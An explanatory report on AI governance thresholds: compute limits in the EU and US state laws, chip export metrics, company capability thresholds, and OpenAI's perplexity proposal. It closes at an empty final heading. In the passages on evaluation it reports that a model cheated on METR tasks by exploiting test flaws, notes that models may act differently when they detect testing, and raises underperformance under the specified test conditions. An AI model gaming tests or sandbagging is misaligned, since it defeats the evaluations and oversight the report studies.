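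The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026. That month inspectors visited the Bushehr power station, their only inspection in Iran since a second war began in February. They have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told them about just before the 2025 strikes, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

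Iran says inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens to attack. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and it objected when the State Department offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iraq had a similar fear in the 1990s. Unlike Iraq, Iran had a large declared stock when the inspectors lost track of it. On 12 November Donald Trump suggested that a deal was unnecessary.

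## How do AI laws and export controls count computing power?

Governments regulate computing power through export controls on chips and through AI laws that apply to the operations a developer runs on those chips to train a model. The 2015 nuclear agreement similarly limited both Iran's centrifuges and the enriched uranium they produced.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to notify the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. According to Heim and Koessler, no publicly known model had reached the 10^26 threshold by April 2024, though one seemed to have passed the biological threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Three U.S. states have since written 10^26 into their own laws, and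 the European Union uses 10^25.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Company test for the fuller duties | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American executive order of 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
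| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

### Duties and prohibitions

None of these rules sets a maximum for training compute. California's act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires any developer that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model to publish a short report on each model it releases, tell the state about serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Developers that also have revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

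New York and Illinois copied most of this but give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. They also come closer to a prohibition. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the administrative costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same rule. The statement covers details such as addresses, owners and contacts, and neither act makes the filing depend on whether the model is safe. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

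New York first passed a stricter law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The legislature repealed that version before it took effect and cut the maximum penalty to $3 million. The new version is closer to California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests this may make it easier for developers to comply in several states.

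The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for neglecting its duties. It can also call for a model's recall.

The EU act places lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, on developers of any "general-purpose" model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally include a model in this class if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. An earlier draft had proposed 10^22, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes. The Commission raised the figure because the smallest models it had used as examples came from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not mean to regulate. The number is only an indication, so a model trained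 with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech falls outside the class, while an unusually versatile smaller model can fall inside it. For much the same reason, the 1990 definition of a battle tank combined measurements with a description of function.

### What goes into the count

A developer rarely trains a large model in one uninterrupted run. It experiments on small models, abandons some attempts, uses other models to generate training data, and then does post-training. Whether the final model exceeds a threshold can depend on which of these operations count.

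The state laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". They don't mention failed runs or synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. The European guidelines are much more detailed. For the 10^25 threshold, a developer should generally count all computation that contributed to the model's abilities.

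| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Evaluations and other tests |
| Writing private synthetic data, including samples thrown away | Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights go into the new one | Training a larger model that the new one learns from |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |
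| | Training the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computing power used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find those ten. If the experiment fails and the developer discards everything, none of it counts. An inspector checking this would have to know why the developer ran each job as well as how large it was.

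The largest omission concerns distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^26 operations training a large model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token. The developer then uses it to generate a trillion tokens of text, which takes another 4 × 10^23 operations at roughly two per parameter for each token. A small model with 70 billion parameters trains on that text and other data, 15 trillion tokens in all, which takes 6.3 × 10^24. The European count for the small model includes generating the text but excludes training the large model. The total is 6.7 × 10^24, below the threshold of 10^25, although training the large model took twenty times the threshold. The exclusion has a practical advantage, since a developer that distills another company's model often can't find out how much computation that model's training took.

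New York's first bill would have closed this gap with a clause that the amended act lacks. The clause covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the smaller model's final training run cost more than $5 million. The small model in the example would need about 3.5 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at half their peak rate. That would cost $6.4 million at $1.80 an hour, the price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, so the clause would have covered the model.

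Developers can also choose how precise their numbers are. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. The European guidelines count all operations equally, so a developer that switches to 8-bit numbers can finish a given run in about half the time, but the count stays the same. If the guidelines counted 8-bit operations half as much as 16-bit ones, the switch would also halve the count.

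The Commission's 30% margin of error matters most near the threshold of 10^25 operations, where a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 may have used 10.4 × 10^24.

### When is a modified model new?

The EU has to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes over the developer's duties, much as START I's negotiators had to decide when a modified missile became a new type. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the cutoff at one-third of the computation used to train the original model. The Commission expects few companies to cross it at present. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, another company could use almost 10^25 to modify it without taking on those duties, even though that is about the systemic-risk threshold for a new model.

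This rule measures how much computation the modifier uses, which can be a poor guide to how much the model changes. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset quickly changed a model's abilities, using far less than a third of the original computation. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve finished models, such as fine-tuning and giving them tools. Most improved test results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

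The American state laws don't set a fraction of computing power above which a change to a model counts as substantial. A developer must report on a "substantially modified" version of its own model, and large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide what is substantial. This can cover a change that takes little computing power but has large effects, though it leaves the decision to the company.

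### Regulating companies instead of models

The first New York bill also included a spending test, defining a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on the computation for such models. At half of peak speed and $1.80 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $101 million, so in 2024 one training run at the computing threshold was just enough to meet the test. As hardware gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations each year, so the test would gradually have exempted larger runs.

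The revenue test that replaced it is easier to check, because companies already track their sales. But it is a weaker guide to danger, since a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no customers could train the world's most capable model and face only the basic duties.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose regulating mainly at the level of the company. They argue that many risks come from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its models from theft and what it does with models it hasn't released. They suggest applying the rules to companies that spend above a set amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. This would cover the start-up, even if it split one training run into several. It would miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model,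 and accountants would have to agree on which salaries and buildings count as AI research spending.

A bill introduced in Congress in 2026 combines the two approaches. According to PolicyRisk, it keeps 10^26 as the threshold for a frontier model. A "large" developer would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. A "very large" developer would need more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Developers in each tier would also have all the duties of the tiers below, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The start-up without customers would still fall outside the upper tiers. The state laws may not last, because President Trump wants Congress to override state rules on AI development, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements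 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports.

### For and against counting operations

Heim and Koessler value training compute largely because a developer can calculate it in advance. The developer can then strengthen its security before there is a model to steal. A cloud company can also notice that a customer is using a very large amount of computation without seeing the customer's data or model design. A developer that cuts its computation to stay below the threshold will usually get a weaker model. Because large runs are expensive, most universities and small firms fall below the threshold.

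Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023 that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. The usual formula of six operations per parameter per training token gives about 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, less than a fifth as many. Hooker recommended thresholds that adjust as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

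California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection in September 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill that used 10^26, warning that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but much lighter duties. That fits Heim and Koessler's view of the threshold as a first filter.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, reject the premise more completely. They point out that Ukraine's army uses AI models with only millions of parameters on cheap hardware, and that a Chinese-origin dataset exists for training systems to find radars and missile equipment on American destroyers. They would define a dangerous system by its effects and its users' intentions. Their examples show that a threshold of 10^26 operations is useless for regulating targeting software. The state laws aim instead to find general models that might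 help someone make a biological weapon or might escape their developer's control.

### A fixed number drifts

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a result that once took *C* operations will take

C ÷ g^t

after *t* years. The table applies this to a model that originally took 10^26.

| Improvement each year | Operations needed after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
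|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 4 times | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

The lowest rate comes from an OpenAI study of image recognition between 2012 and 2019. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement each year, though their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that the rate was about four times a year. Later that year, Ho and other colleagues combined many benchmarks and got estimates higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

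The rate may also depend on the size of the model. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the measured progress came from methods that help most at large scale, so small models had improved more slowly than the average rate. All these studies measure general performance, such as predicting text or passing tests. Nobody has a comparable figure for how quickly the computing power needed to train a model that can help design a weapon is falling.

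Companies keep training larger models, so the number above any fixed threshold grows. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 floating-point operations by the end of 2028. They expected a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far to cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year.

These two trends call for opposite changes to the threshold. A regulator that wants to catch every model above a certain level of ability has to lower the threshold as efficiency improves, while one that wants to watch only the leading developers has to raise it as they build larger models. California's legislature chose to focus on the leading developers, acknowledging that models behind the frontier might also become catastrophically dangerous but leaving them to future legislation. From January 2027, a state agency must advise every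 year on whether the law's definitions are still suitable. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament. Any change must be in line with the "state of the art", which leaves open whether to raise or lower the threshold. The AI Act gives more efficient hardware as one possible reason for a change. Heim and Koessler object that better hardware makes an operation cheaper without making the resulting model more capable. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review of the threshold was on the Commission's list for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models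 would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

The amount of computation was a better guide to a model's ability when most of it went into pre-training, where the model learns a little from every token it reads. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens and get a single score for the result. The operations used in reinforcement learning count towards the thresholds, but each can add much more or much less ability than one used in pre-training. The gains from reinforcement learning have been especially large in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

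The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, released in January 2025, and later said this step cost $294,000. In total, training R1 took about a third of the operations set by the European threshold, yet R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models, on several mathematics and programming tests. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which it outperformed.

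Inference weakens the link further, because a model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10^17 to write a million. The longer answer may be much better, but the training count is the same. The operator can also increase the computation used per answer at any time after release.

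### From computer speed to chip speed

Export officials can't see how a foreign buyer will use a chip, so they measure its peak speed. They then need a way to compare chips that work with numbers of different lengths.

The American computer limits of the 1990s gave more weight to longer numbers. Officials multiplied a machine's speed by

1/3 + (number length in bits ÷ 96)

so an operation on 64-bit numbers counted as one and an operation on 32-bit numbers as two-thirds. The formula that replaced this in 2006 counted only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, which suited weapons simulations and weather forecasts. AI chips do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the formula missed most of what made them useful.

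In October 2022 the United States introduced a measure for AI chips that it now calls total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

The export rules multiply a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. If a chip works with several lengths, the highest result counts. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, 989 × 16 gives about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each operation counts half as much, so the result is the same. The AI laws ignore number length. Under either method, a company can't lower its figure by switching between 16-bit and 8-bit numbers.

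The 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other. Both figures closely matched Nvidia's A100, which scored 4,992 and had links of 600 gigabytes a second.

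### Chips built to the rule

To avoid the controls, a chip had to miss only one of the two conditions. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it made the H800 by slowing the links of the H100, which ran at 900. Both chips kept their full processing speed for AI work. Navies in the 1920s also designed to a limit, building cruisers right up to 10,000 tons, but a chip company can adjust a finished design in months.

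| Chip | Total processing performance | Links (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | 4,800 |

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and partly made up for their slow links by reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. Gupta and Reddie cite DeepSeek as evidence that hardware thresholds don't reliably hold back capable developers. The case is stronger evidence that this threshold was badly drawn, since the H800 was almost as useful as the chip the rule kept out of China.

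In October 2023 the American government dropped the link speed test, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. This covered both the A800 and the H800. But a company could still have sold several smaller chips, each below 4,800, for the buyer to connect, so the government added a measure called performance density. This is a chip's total processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres. For an H100 it is 15,800 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

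| Treatment of data-centre chips under the 2023 rule | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest controls | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Strictest controls | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter controls | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lighter controls | 1,600 or more, but below 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Small, dense chips are easy to combine into a powerful machine, so the density test controls them at a lower score. To avoid these controls, a designer has to spread the same performance over more silicon, which costs more.

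Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell below every threshold in this table. Its score was about 2,370, just under the 2,400 limit. At that score it also needed a density below 3.2, and it met that limit by using a piece of silicon as large as the H100's. On a chip of 400 square millimetres, the same score would have given a density of about 5.92 and brought the strictest controls.

The H20 was slow at training but had faster memory than the H100. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again and again, so memory speed often limits inference. The 2023 metrics measured only calculation. Reinforcement learning and long answers both depend on generating text, so as they became more important, the H20 became more valuable than its score suggested.

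### Memory, quotas and shares of sales

The United States began to control exports of high-speed memory in December 2024, based on the memory's data rate per square millimetre. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 chip needed an export licence. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. The government imposed this requirement by letter, without publishing a new general threshold. That summer it agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the sales revenue.

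The Biden administration had tried a different unit in its last week. Its framework of January 2025 would have given most countries a quota for imported chips, measured in total processing performance. The standard quota was 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. At half their peak rate, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in 47 days. The quotas would have capped many countries' computing power, although exemptions and government agreements could have raised the cap. The framework would also have controlled exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies were due to comply with most of it.

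In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a share of the revenue going to the American government. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its licensing policy so that a chip can qualify for case-by-case review if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is below both limits, but Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds them, with a total processing performance of about 36,000 and a memory speed of about 8,000 gigabytes a second.

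Under the new policy, a company may ship China at most half as much of a product as it has shipped to American customers. A laboratory in the United States must also test the chips, so the government doesn't have to rely on the maker's figures.

The older threshold of 4,800 still determines which chips need a licence. Before 2026, officials were expected to refuse applications for China above it, so it worked as a ceiling. For chips between 4,800 and 21,000, it can now work as a trigger for requiring a licence. The H200 scores almost seven times as high as the H20, which needed special permission nine months earlier. Supporters of the sales argue that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Gupta and Reddie think the reversal happened because the danger was never defined, so the argument turned to trade and industry. The government could have defended 21,000 by estimating what Chinese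 developers could do with the additional chips, but the limit sits just above the score of another existing product, AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900.

These export rules apply to chips that cross a border. Chinese companies have generally been able to rent the same chips in data centres abroad, and neither the processing score nor the quota on shipments to China counts that use.

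## Can a rule limit what an AI system is able to do?

People worry about what AI models can do, which limits on chips or operations restrict only indirectly. A rule about ability would cover a small model that could help someone make a nerve agent and exempt a huge one that only forecasts the weather. Lawmakers also wouldn't have to tighten it each time developers learned to get the same performance from less computation. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* for testing directly, in isolated environments, which tasks a model completes and whether it stays within its permissions.

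The main objection is that a developer often learns what a model can do only after building it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. Under a ceiling on ability, a developer could break the law without knowing it and then have a forbidden model that a thief could copy. Banning its release would only partly help, because companies also use unreleased models internally. A trigger is easier to apply, since the developer needs a test result only before the next step, such as release.

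Developers can narrow the gap by testing more often. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment whenever a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or had received six months of post-training improvements. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computation. This schedule works if ability grows smoothly, but a new ability could still appear between tests.

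### Levels that companies set for themselves

The large AI companies already use capability thresholds, which they write and apply themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model is rated High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

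In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

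In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. It released the model that month but restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group. The High and Critical levels in its 2025 framework are therefore triggers for safeguards, which a High model needs before release and a Critical model also needs during development.

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. The second covers new weapons that could do far more damage. A separate threshold for AI research is met if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress and kept it there. OpenAI's Critical level for research, as defined in 2025, was harder to reach. One way to reach it was to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to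 sustain that pace for several months.

| Threshold | What testers measure | What someone has to judge | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Success in hacking contests, on simulated networks and in searches for software flaws | Whether the model would also succeed against well-defended real systems | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and under the oversight of a board committee |
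| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | Knowledge of laboratory work, and how much better people plan with the model's help | Whether that help would get a real attacker past the hardest steps | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, AI research | How fast models improve and how much of the work AI does | Whether AI caused the speed-up and whether it will last | The same two people |

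One of Anthropic's trials shows how much depends on the judgement. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Volunteers with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the added risk acceptable and that fivefold or more might add significant risk. Although the result was below 2.8, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold, so it turned on stricter safeguards as a precaution. In July, OpenAI likewise treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

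In both cases the company chose the more cautious reading. But the same company builds the model, writes the threshold, runs many of the tests and loses sales if the results are unfavorable, so outsiders have to trust it to choose caution again.

The twofold speed-up is the hardest of these thresholds to measure in time. Suppose an index of ability normally rises by 15 points a year, and each reading may be off by up to 3 points. If the pace doubles, the index gains an extra 3.75 points in three months. The error on the difference between two readings is about 4.2 points (3 × √2), so nobody could yet be confident that the pace had changed. After six months the extra gain is 7.5 points, which should be visible. The company would then have to work out whether AI had caused the speed-up, since more chips or a good idea from a human researcher could also double the pace.

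### One model, several scores

METR, a research group that tests advanced models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

Suppose a model tries one task ten times. It succeeds honestly four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours under the first rule, about 71 hours under the second and more than 270 hours under the third.

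The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. A ceiling of 100 hours would have allowed the model under two of the scoring rules and banned it under the third. Each rule can be defended. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but finding the flaw may have taken skill, and cheating does not obviously make a model safer. The longer figures are also less reliable, because METR has few tasks that would take a person that long.

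The software around a model can matter just as much. It passes information to the model, gives it tools and controls what information it keeps from earlier steps. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory.

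The standard software is better for comparing companies, because it treats every model the same. The higher score is more relevant for a safety limit, since an attacker would use whatever software works best. But someone may write better software after the test, so a failure doesn't prove that a model can't do something, though a success proves that it can. The same is true of a cruise missile's test flight.

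Money matters too. If a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^n

after *n* attempts. That comes to about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and over 99% after five hundred. A tester who can afford ten attempts and an attacker who can afford five hundred would reach opposite conclusions about the same model. According to Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, a summary of an interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, company safety policies often fail to say how much computation testers should spend when looking for dangerous abilities. Brown's example of a hidden ability was that GPT-5.5 could disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry, given enough computation and suitable software around it.

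A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in use.

A legal limit on a test score would therefore have to specify the version of the model, the software, the tools, the budget and how cheating is treated. Specifying these conditions would make scores repeatable, but a developer could then comply by making the model do badly only under those conditions.

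### An index as a limit

A regulator could avoid relying on any one test by using an index that combines many. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index draws on dozens of published tests. It gives each model an ability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The model's expected score on the test is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 150 should score 50% and a model at 160 should score 73%.

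This works even if models don't all take the same tests. Epoch AI can add harder tests as older ones become too easy to tell models apart, and a developer gains little by training its model to do well on one test.

Using the index as a limit would cause new difficulties. Adding a test or a model changes the fit, so an unchanged model could be just under the limit in March and just over it in June. The rule would need a frozen edition of the index and a way to convert scores when the tests in that edition became too easy. Testing conditions would still matter, because if weak software lowers a model's score on every test, averaging the tests does not remove the error, just as combining seismic readings did not remove the bias between Nevada and Kazakhstan.

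A ceiling would also change developers' incentives. Today developers publish high scores because customers like them, and Epoch AI can collect the results. A developer just above the limit would instead want lower scores, and might test a weaker version or leave out its best software. An inspector would need access to the strongest version and enough computing power to test it properly.

A regulator would also have to decide where to put the limit. Two models that both score 155 could have quite different strengths, one in mathematics and the other in biology, and the index was not designed to show which of them could help someone make a weapon. To defend a particular number, the regulator would need evidence that dangerous abilities usually appear around it.

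### Predicting the next token

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on a simpler measure, perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that developers should compare models by their perplexity.

During pre-training, a model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a text of *T* tokens, let *p₁* be the probability the model gave to the token that really came first, *p₂* the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Then

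log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) ÷ T

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity), when the logarithms are natural ones

Log-perplexity is also called cross-entropy loss, or simply loss, and lower is better. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the correct tokens in a four-token text. Its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83, so on average the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens.

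A model that predicts a text better can store it in fewer bits. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that a computer can use the model's probabilities to store a text without losing anything, and that the average negative base-2 logarithm of the probabilities assigned to the actual tokens gives the number of bits needed per token.

OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the approximate values below and the abilities that OpenAI links to them. The perplexities assume natural logarithms, which are usual in AI research.

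| Model | Log-perplexity per token | Perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model that OpenAI tried on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing questions |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

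A rule would have to name the base of the logarithm, because 0.70 in natural units (nats) is 1.01 in bits. In nats, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the correct token rises from 37% to 47%.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring out what the model can do. He thinks new and surprising abilities emerge mainly when prediction improves, which makes the loss a better guide to future abilities than tests of known ones.

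Pachocki's main example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year before the model at about 0.76 began answering long-standing questions one after another. He expects more such jumps between 0.70 and 0.68, but says OpenAI doesn't know what the new abilities will be and may not be testing for them.

Pachocki also expects AI to speed up research on pre-training, perhaps producing an "avalanche" of fundamental advances as soon as 2027. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026. Free Press Journal reports that the company attributes this mostly to long-term research and spending on computation, and only partly to automation. Pachocki thinks AI will help with safety research too, but probably not enough to keep up, and he expects current ways of auditing models to become less reliable.

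He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Crossing a limit would require reaching a concrete milestone. His example, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. An industry standard would set the first limit and specify what developers must achieve before passing it, and a series of further limits would follow. Developers would also agree on how to test models that cross a limit, and how to challenge the arguments for their safety, before anyone used them.

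Lower perplexity means a more capable model, so this limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity. It would partly answer the objection about timing, because a developer can measure the loss throughout pre-training and stop before the model crosses the limit. A developer could also predict that a planned run would cross the limit and decide not to start it. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

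Nobody can yet predict in the same way which abilities come with a given loss. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Pachocki largely agrees. He wrote that the abilities were not obvious in advance, and he treats this as a reason to stop before the next unknown range. But if nobody can predict the abilities, it is also hard to argue for a limit of 0.70 over, say, 0.72.

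The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not say how to measure the safety milestone or who would verify it. If a successor to today's monitors only had to work in a laboratory demonstration, developers would pass the limit much sooner than if it had to catch real misbehaviour for a year.

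### What perplexity leaves out

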